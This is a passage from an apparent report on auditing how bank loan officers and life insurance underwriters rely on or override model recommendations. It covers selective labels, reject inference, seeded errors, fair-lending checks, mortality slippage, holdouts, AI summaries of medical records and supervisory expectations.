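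The auditor may learn sooner whether officers chose safer applicants than the model predicted. Suppose the model's estimates for these 150 applicants averaged 20 per cent, which implies 30 defaults. Chance is unlikely to explain why only 18 defaulted, so the officers probably had useful information. They may still have approved too many people, because an applicant can be safer than the model predicted and still too risky to lend to. The comparison also assumes that the model is accurate for applicants below its cut-off, to whom the bank has rarely lent.

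Sorting the loans by the officers' stated reasons can also help. Suppose officers gave "new contract verified" as the reason for 90 loans, of which six defaulted, and "other" for 60 loans, of which 12 defaulted. The default rate for "other" is 20 per cent, with an interval of about 12 to 32 per cent, so those loans probably lost money. For the loans with a verified contract, the interval is about 3 to 14 per cent, which is inconclusive. The auditor should choose the categories before looking at the results, because sorting the loans in 20 different ways will probably produce a category that looks bad by chance.

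### Applicants with no repayment record

The auditor can't judge the 280 applicants whom officers declined against the model's recommendation in the same way, because the bank never lent to them. The officers cost the bank 140,000 if all of them would have repaid, and saved it 1.26 million if all would have defaulted. The overrides saved money if more than 28 of the 280 would have defaulted, but the bank's records can't show whether that many would have.

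When people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, researchers call it the selective-labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing lending algorithms only on approved applicants misrepresents how accurate and fair the algorithms are for applicants as a whole.

The bank can't solve the problem by using the model's own estimates. If the model estimated these 280 applicants' average risk of default at 5 per cent, that would imply 14 defaults, and the overrides would look like a mistake. But the officers may have declined these applicants because of information the model didn't have.

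### Ways to estimate the missing outcomes

Each of the main remedies depends on different assumptions:

| Remedy | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Blind second review | The second officer can predict repayment and doesn't share the first officer's mistaken beliefs |
| Approving a small random sample | Chance alone determines who gets a loan, and the bank treats these borrowers like any others |
| Comparing strict and lenient officers | Officers receive similar files, rank applicants in the same order, and affect repayment only by approving or declining |
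| Statistical inference | Declined applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with the same recorded data, and every type of applicant had some chance of approval |

A blind second review is the quickest way to check officers' overrides. Second officers judge a sample of files without seeing the model's recommendation or the first decision. The sample should include files that the first officers approved, so that the second officers can't assume every file was a decline. Suppose they decline 50 of 100 files that the first officers declined against the model's recommendation, and 10 of 100 that the first officers approved. They evidently see problems in many of the same files as the first officers did. But both groups may share a mistaken belief, for example that restaurants in general are bad risks. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021)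 proposes using agreement between experts to help fill in missing outcomes. In its simulations, this worked better than the alternatives except when the experts shared a bias.

Lending to a random sample provides repayment records. *Model Management Best Practices*, from the credit-scoring company FICO, suggests that a lender with many high-side overrides consider approving a small portion of them to see how they perform. The bank could choose 100 of the 280 applicants by lottery. If 20 defaulted, the interval for the default rate would be about 13 to 29 per cent, which would support the officers' decisions. If only five defaulted, it would be about 2 to 11 per cent, which would suggest, but not quite prove, that the officers were too strict. The bank should leave out anyone who shows signs of fraud or clearly can't afford the loan, so the results would apply only to the remaining applicants.

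The same experiment costs much more with applicants whom the model would decline. If their average risk of default was 25 per cent, lending to 100 of them would lose the bank about 75,000. A default can also harm the borrower. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that a random sample of all applicants would show how well methods for estimating missing outcomes work, but that it is very costly to obtain.

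A bank can compare strict and lenient officers instead of deliberately making risky loans. Harding and Vasconcelos found that managers differed in how they adjusted the scorecard's ratings. A bank can use these differences if it assigns files at random, as the Chinese lender described earlier did. Suppose strict officers review half of the 7,000 files and decline 210, while lenient officers review the other half and decline 70. The lenient officers make 140 more loans. If 185 of their loans default, compared with 157 of the strict officers' loans, the extra loans have apparently added 28 defaults, a rate of 20 per cent.

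That is only weak support for the strict officers' decisions, because the number of defaults among thousands of loans varies so much by chance that the interval for the default rate on the extra loans runs from zero to about 45 per cent. The comparison also doesn't cover applicants whom even lenient officers would decline, and it can be misleading if one officer is strict with restaurants while another is strict with builders.

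Reject inference uses the records of approved applicants to estimate how declined applicants would have performed. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that lenders can do this by giving more weight to some approved applicants or by extrapolating from them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how information seen only by the decision-maker complicates such estimates. If officers act on facts that the bank didn't record, the data may support only a range of estimates. This is a serious problem for auditing overrides, because officers are supposed to override the model when they have information the model lacks.

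*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) found that reject inference had only modest potential, even for building credit-scoring models. Correcting a model's evaluation for the rejected applicants missing from the data was more promising. Using the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept improved estimated profit by about 8 per cent.

The bank could start with a blind second review of the 280 applicants in this audit, then lend to a random sample of similar future applicants. The model rates such applicants as good risks, so the experiment may make money.

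### Testing for unequal treatment

Overrides can introduce discrimination even if the model is fair. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003) mentions Deposit Guaranty, a lender found to have favoured non-minority applicants when overriding its scoring system. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most lender overrides are either no better than random or favour already advantaged groups.

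Suppose the 3,000 applicants whom the model would decline belong to two groups. Officers approve 108 of 1,800 in group A, or 6.0 per cent, and 42 of 1,200 in group B, or 3.5 per cent. If officers were equally likely to approve applicants from either group, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 500 audits. The auditor can be fairly confident that the difference is real, but its cause may be a difference between the files:

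| Model's estimate of the chance of default | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15% | 96 of 1,200 (8%) | 24 of 300 (8%) |
| Above 15% | 12 of 600 (2%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| All | 108 of 1,800 (6.0%) | 42 of 1,200 (3.5%) |

In this example, officers treated applicants with similar scores alike. Group A had more overrides because more of its applicants were close to the cut-off, where weaker evidence can justify an approval. If officers had approved 8 per cent of group A and 4 per cent of group B in the same score band, the auditor would need to check individual files for another explanation.

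Comparing similar files can also hide discrimination. Group A's files may contain more evidence to support an override because officers telephoned those applicants more often or told them which documents would help. An auditor who compares only files with the same amount of evidence might then find no difference. In the San Francisco collection, Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee describes tests of banks in which customers of colour less often received information that could strengthen their applications. The auditor should therefore compare telephone calls and requests for documents as well as decisions.

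Default rates offer another check, though a weak one here because there are so few loans. If officers demanded stronger evidence from group B, its approved applicants might default less often. Suppose 14 of the 108 approved applicants in group A defaulted (13 per cent) and four of the 42 in group B (10 per cent). That difference could easily be chance. The auditor should also test whether the 280 high-side overrides affected the two groups unequally.

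The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau recently revised Regulation B, a US rule on lending discrimination. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) explains that the regulation no longer treats a neutral practice as discriminatory merely because it harms one group more than another. It still prohibits lenders from using neutral criteria as an intentional proxy for a protected characteristic. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the Bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

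The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026) reported in November that it remained in force despite a new lawsuit. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) says that the two sides in an earlier case will file arguments until January 2027. Whatever the courts decide, the rule doesn't allow an officer to hold two groups to different standards because of who they are, so a gap in override rates is still a good reason to investigate whether that happened.

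### What a low override rate means

A bank may have few overrides because its model is good or because nobody is checking it. Two banks with 10,000 applications each could produce the same override report:

| | Bank with a good model | Bank with weak checking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong recommendations that officers override | 48 | 48 |
| Right recommendations that officers override | 2 | 2 |
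| Override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wrong recommendations that officers follow | 12 | 552 |

Even the share of overrides that are correct is the same, at 96 per cent. The report leaves out the wrong recommendations that officers followed, which are the best evidence of whether officers are checking the recommendations.

Harding and Vasconcelos found that managers at the American bank changed the scorecard's ratings less over time, which could mean that the scorecard had improved or that managers had come to rely on it more. The OCC handbook describes a similar ambiguity in exceptions to lending policy. A bank with no exceptions may have a policy so loose or vague that almost any loan complies, while a bank with many may be taking too much risk or have too strict a policy.

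Records of how officers worked can help show whether they checked the AI's recommendations. If they usually spent 90 seconds on a file and rarely opened the bank statements, they probably didn't check much. Longer times don't prove that they did, because an officer can leave a document open for ten minutes without reading it.

Seeded cases are a more direct test because the bank knows which recommendations are wrong. If officers performed as they did on real files, they would catch about 48 of 60 seeded errors at the bank with the good model and about five at the bank with weak checking.

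Suppose officers at a third bank with the same override report catch 33 of 60 wrong recommendations, or 55 per cent, with an interval of about 42 to 67 per cent. They are clearly checking some files, but they miss many errors. The auditor can also use this rate to estimate how many real errors officers missed. If the 48 correct overrides represent 55 per cent of the model's real errors, the model made about 87 and officers missed about 39. Allowing for the uncertainty in the catch rate, they missed between 24 and 65.

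This estimate assumes the seeded errors are as hard to catch as real ones. It also requires the bank to know which overrides were right, so it works best for errors the bank can confirm from documents, such as a misread income figure. The auditor should also check how often officers overrode correct recommendations among the seeded files.

### What to do with the results

The same override rate can call for different responses, depending on the other evidence:

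| What the auditor finds | What it suggests | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| Few overrides, and officers catch most seeded errors | The model makes few errors that officers could detect | Keep testing, and consider having officers review fewer files |
| Few overrides, and officers miss many seeded errors | Officers aren't checking well enough | Find out why, fix the cause and recheck recent decisions |
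| Low-side overrides default clearly less often than the break-even rate | Officers have useful information, or the cut-off is too strict | Add the information to the model or change the cut-off |
| Low-side overrides default clearly more often than the break-even rate | Officers are accepting weak evidence | Require stronger evidence for the reasons that perform badly |
| The interval for low-side overrides includes the break-even rate | The bank has too little data to judge them | Keep the current limits and collect more results |
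| Second officers would approve most high-side overrides | The first officers may be too strict | Require more specific reasons and approve a random sample |
| Override rates differ between groups even for similar files | Officers may be treating people unequally | Have someone independent re-examine the files, and restrict officers' discretion in the meantime |

Suppose the bank with 10,000 applications also finds that its officers catch 33 of 60 seeded errors. This is its clearest reason to act, because even the upper end of the interval for their catch rate is well below the 80 per cent target used earlier. The bank should find out which errors officers missed and whether they had enough time to catch them. The 18 defaults don't justify banning low-side overrides, and the bank shouldn't assume that officers were right about the 280 applicants they turned away.

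## Setting and auditing reliance in insurance underwriting

A life insurance underwriter decides whether to accept an applicant and assigns a risk class, which sets the price. An American insurer's classes might run from "super preferred" for the healthiest non-smokers down to "standard", with surcharges for people in poorer health. Suppose the model recommends super preferred for a man who belongs in standard, and the underwriter moves him to a class in between. The new class is still wrong, so a report that counts only right and wrong classes would list her override as a failure, even though it brought the price closer to the right one.

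*Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting* (Hu and Kocisak, 2026) gives an example of what such an error costs. If a 35-year-old man buys a 20-year policy for $250,000 and the insurer puts him in the super preferred class instead of standard, the present value of its expected claims might rise by $69. If one review in five corrected an error of that size, the insurer could justify spending only about $14 on each review. Errors on older applicants and larger policies cost more.

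Life insurance claims also take much longer than loan defaults to reveal mistakes. Most 35-year-olds outlive a 20-year policy whatever their risk class, so an insurer has to see many deaths before it can tell whether it classified people correctly. Klein and Li (2023) surveyed 24 life insurers for the *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report*. One insurer had received only eight death claims in three years from customers who had skipped medical tests.

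### Who may skip the medical tests

Life insurers traditionally asked applicants to have a physical examination and give blood and urine samples. In accelerated underwriting, insurers use a model or a set of rules to decide who may skip these tests. The inputs are typically the application form, prescription history, driving record and information that insurers share about earlier applications. Applicants who don't qualify still take the tests.

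Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025) covers 30 American insurers. On average, 59 per cent of applications were eligible for accelerated underwriting based on the applicant's age, the product and the amount of cover, up from 42 per cent in the 2021 survey. For 12 per cent of applications, the accelerated process was fully automated. The median time to a decision was seven days with accelerated underwriting and 22 days with traditional underwriting.

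Skipping the tests means missing some illnesses. Insurers call the result *mortality slippage*, the percentage by which deaths will exceed the number expected after full underwriting. Two-thirds of the insurers that answered Gen Re put theirs between 6 and 15 per cent. An insurer can accept some slippage if faster decisions bring in enough extra business, but it has to know roughly how much slippage it has.

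### Random holdouts and post-issue audits

Insurers can't wait decades for policyholders to die, so they use two quicker checks. In a *random holdout*, the insurer randomly picks some applicants who qualify to skip the tests and tests them anyway before making an offer. In a *post-issue audit*, it sells the policy first and then obtains the customer's medical records. Gen Re found that 59 per cent of insurers used holdouts. For audits, 41 per cent obtained a doctor's report and 41 per cent obtained electronic health records, and some may have used both.

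An insurer may also audit policies that look suspicious, but Munich Re, a reinsurer, warns that these targeted audits are less useful for estimating slippage because they cover the cases most likely to be wrong.

Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting* combines random checks on more than 33,000 people in 30 programmes, who applied between 2013 and 2023:

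| | Random holdouts | Post-issue audits |
|---|---|---|
| Check agreed with the accelerated risk class | 77% | 86% |
| Estimated mortality slippage | 12% | 15% |

The audits found fewer errors but more slippage, because a few serious errors matter more than many small ones. Klein and Li's figures show how. The table uses the average holdout results that insurers expected for 2022, with Klein and Li's own estimates of how each error affects deaths:

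| Result of full underwriting | Applicants in 100 | Deaths relative to the class assigned | Effect on total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better class | 8 | 75% | −2 points |
| Same class | 71 | 100% | 0 |
| Up to two classes worse | 13 | 125% | +3.25 points |
| More than two classes worse | 3 | 200% | +3 points |
| Undisclosed smoker | 3 | 200% | +3 points |
| Should have been declined or postponed | 2 | 600% | +10 points |

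Total slippage is about 17 per cent, and ten percentage points of that come from the two applicants whom the insurer should have turned away. Each of them adds as much as 20 applicants misclassified by one or two classes. The result also depends heavily on the 600 per cent figure, which is partly a matter of judgement. At 300 per cent, slippage would be about 11 per cent.

The two checks catch different errors. Laboratory tests can detect nicotine even when an applicant's doctor doesn't know that they smoke. Medical records are better at revealing substance use and illnesses that the applicant didn't disclose. According to Munich Re, people who are hiding something serious are more likely to withdraw when an insurer asks them for a blood sample. If three in 100 applicants are hiding a serious illness and two of them withdraw, the holdout finds one case among 98. But the insurer doesn't test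 most applicants, so nearly everyone else who is hiding a serious illness and would withdraw if tested gets a policy.

Audits sometimes show less slippage than holdouts. Across 2019–2022, Klein and Li estimated slippage at 15 per cent from holdouts and 9 per cent from audits, the reverse of Munich Re's pattern. Their figures come from at most 15 insurers in any year and give each insurer equal weight, regardless of size.

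A single insurer's results can be very uncertain. The small insurers in Gen Re's survey received about 19,500 applications each in 2024, and about 57 per cent of those were eligible for acceleration. An insurer that held out 4 per cent of the eligible applicants, the average in Klein and Li's survey, would test about 450 people a year. If 400 completed the tests and eight turned out to be people it should have declined, the rate of missed declines would be 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1 to 3.9 per cent. On Klein and Li's figures, missed declines in that range could add 5 to 19 points of slippage.

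Hu and Pickett (2026), in *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage Estimates*, trace another source of uncertainty to the assumption that traditional underwriting is right. More tests would not remove this uncertainty. Suppose full underwriting would accept 900 of 1,000 applicants, and the people it declines die at six times the rate of those it accepts. A new process also accepts 900, but it accepts 20 whom full underwriting would decline and declines 20 whom full underwriting would accept. If the 20 whom only the new process declines are ordinary risks, slippage is about 11 per cent. If they are as risky as the 20 whom only full underwriting declines, because the new process detected something that full underwriting missed, slippage is zero. Claims data could settle the question only for people with policies, and PartnerRe's *Surprise Findings* notes that insurers don't track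 the applicants they decline.

An audit can also lead an insurer to cancel a customer's policy. All 15 insurers in Klein and Li's survey that ran audits said they would do so in at least some circumstances if the audit showed that they should have declined the applicant. Since the audit itself may be wrong, an insurer should have someone read the records before it acts.

### What underwriters do with referred cases

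Insurers give underwriters different roles. In Klein and Li's survey, 12 of 23 insurers used one algorithm both to decide who could skip the tests and to set the risk class. At another insurer, the algorithm only screened out unsuitable applicants, and an underwriter decided whether to waive the tests and which class to assign. About half the insurers had a hybrid route, in which an underwriter could generally approve someone without tests based on medical records and her own judgement.

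There is much less public evidence on what underwriters do with a model's recommendation than on what lenders do. The studies of trade creditors and of the Chinese small-business lender measured how far staff departed from a recommendation and what happened to the loans. Gen Re's survey summary doesn't report how often underwriters change the class a model assigns, or whether their changes are right. Munich Re compares the class an applicant received with the class the check supports, so its figures combine the model's mistakes with any the underwriters made.

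An insurer could tell good overrides from bad ones by adding one step to its holdouts. Before the test results arrive, an underwriter reviews the same evidence as the model and records a class. Suppose the model is wrong on 92 of 400 holdouts, the 23 per cent in Munich Re's data. The underwriters change 40 classes. They correct 18 errors, bring seven others closer to the right class and change 15 right classes to wrong ones. The net gain is only three right classes. But if two of the 18 corrections were applicants whom the insurer should have declined, the review was probably worth much more than that count suggests. If the 15 mistakes all put people in a worse class, those customers would pay too much, and some would buy elsewhere.

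Not all of the 74 remaining errors are overreliance. In Munich Re's study, the most common reason for a wrong class was the applicant's build, and the second most common in holdouts was tobacco. If an applicant understates his weight or denies smoking, and nothing else in the file contradicts him, an underwriter has no good reason to override the model. The insurer should ask a second underwriter, who hasn't seen the test results, which errors were detectable from the evidence. Training can help underwriters catch those errors, but catching the rest requires better evidence.

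Electronic health records may provide some of the information underwriters need. Munich Re had underwriters assess more than 800 files with and without these records. Adding them raised the share of applications that underwriters could decide without traditional tests from 68 to 79 per cent. It also revealed some applicants whom the insurer would otherwise have wrongly accepted. But the records take time to read, so insurers increasingly use language models to summarise them.

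### Relying on a summary of medical records

An AI summary can influence the underwriter's decision even if it doesn't recommend one. If it leaves out a heart condition, the underwriter may approve the applicant without knowing there was anything to check. Gen Re's *AI in Life & Health Underwriting* warns that a model can invent details, and that software can misread a scanned page before the model processes it. Translation can also introduce mistakes about what the doctor meant. If the model wrongly reports that a file is complete, the underwriter may not ask for a missing test.

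Links to the source can expose invented details here, as in a credit memo, but someone has to read the record to find omissions, because the summary has no links to what it left out.

If underwriters read every record in full, the summaries would save no time. A panellist at an industry discussion reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *AI and life insurance* asked how much automation an insurer has really created if underwriters must check each fact. Reading a random sample of records is a reasonable compromise. If a full reading takes 40 minutes and a summary takes ten, reading one record in ten as well as its summary brings the average to 14 minutes a file. If 2 per cent of summaries omit something that would change the decision, a sample of 150 files has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such summary. The insurer should read more of the records for large policies, where an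 omission costs more.

The underwriter should set a risk class from the summary before she opens the full record, so that the insurer can see whether an omission from the summary changed her decision. The insurer also has to keep the exact summary she saw, because a language model can produce a different one from the same record the next day, and the insurer could not then tell what she had relied on. It can test whether she notices a contradiction between the summary and the application by giving her cases with one planted in them.

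Some underwriters worry that they will lose the ability to judge a record for themselves. Mohammed, Rengachary and Chittal (2026), in *Inside the Study*, collected more than 400 written responses at an underwriters' conference. One participant wrote that "having everything analyzed and summarized for an underwriter erodes the profession's risk selection". These responses are opinions, not measurements, and the evidence from colonoscopy that AI use erodes skill is mixed. Still, reading a sample of records in full would check the summaries and also give underwriters practice.

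### What supervisors expect

The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, issued an opinion in August 2025 on how insurers should govern AI. Under the opinion, insurers should provide human oversight in proportion to the risk, keep records, train staff and carry out testing. It applies to systems that the AI Act doesn't class as high-risk, so it matters more for car and home insurance than for life and health underwriting, which the Act covers directly.

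US states regulate insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC's 2023 model bulletin states that existing insurance laws apply to decisions made with AI. Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* reports that the bulletin also sets expectations for governance, documentation, testing and oversight of outside suppliers. Roughly half the states had adopted it by October 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

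New York and Colorado have concentrated on unfair discrimination. In a July 2024 circular letter, New York said it expects insurers to test AI systems and outside consumer data for it before using them in underwriting or pricing, and regularly afterwards. Colorado passed a law on the subject in 2021, and a regulation in force since November 2023 requires life insurers to document how they govern and test such data and models. However, Mondaq says that the rules implementing Colorado's legislation have not yet been adopted and that the outlook for AI regulation there is uncertain. Mondaq may be referring to further rules on testing, so an insurer should confirm with the state which rules apply.

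The NAIC's newer evaluation tool deals more directly with reliance. It gives examiners optional sets of questions about an insurer's AI. Twelve states tried it in 2026, and the NAIC has since renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that the working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's meeting of 14–17 November.

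Under that version, examiners consider whether a reviewer has real authority to change or escalate a decision, whether she is qualified to evaluate the tool, and whether the insurer can show that the review works. Examiners also request documents to support what managers tell them. However, regulators may leave out rule-based systems and some simpler statistical models. An insurer that uses fixed rules to decide who skips the tests might therefore avoid these questions, even though its underwriters can also rely too much on rules.

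Legal 500 mentions override and escalation rates as ways to show that review works, but a low override rate is as ambiguous here as in lending. An examiner would get better evidence from holdout cases in which underwriters recorded a risk class before the test results arrived, because these cases show which of the model's errors the underwriters caught and which of its correct answers they changed.
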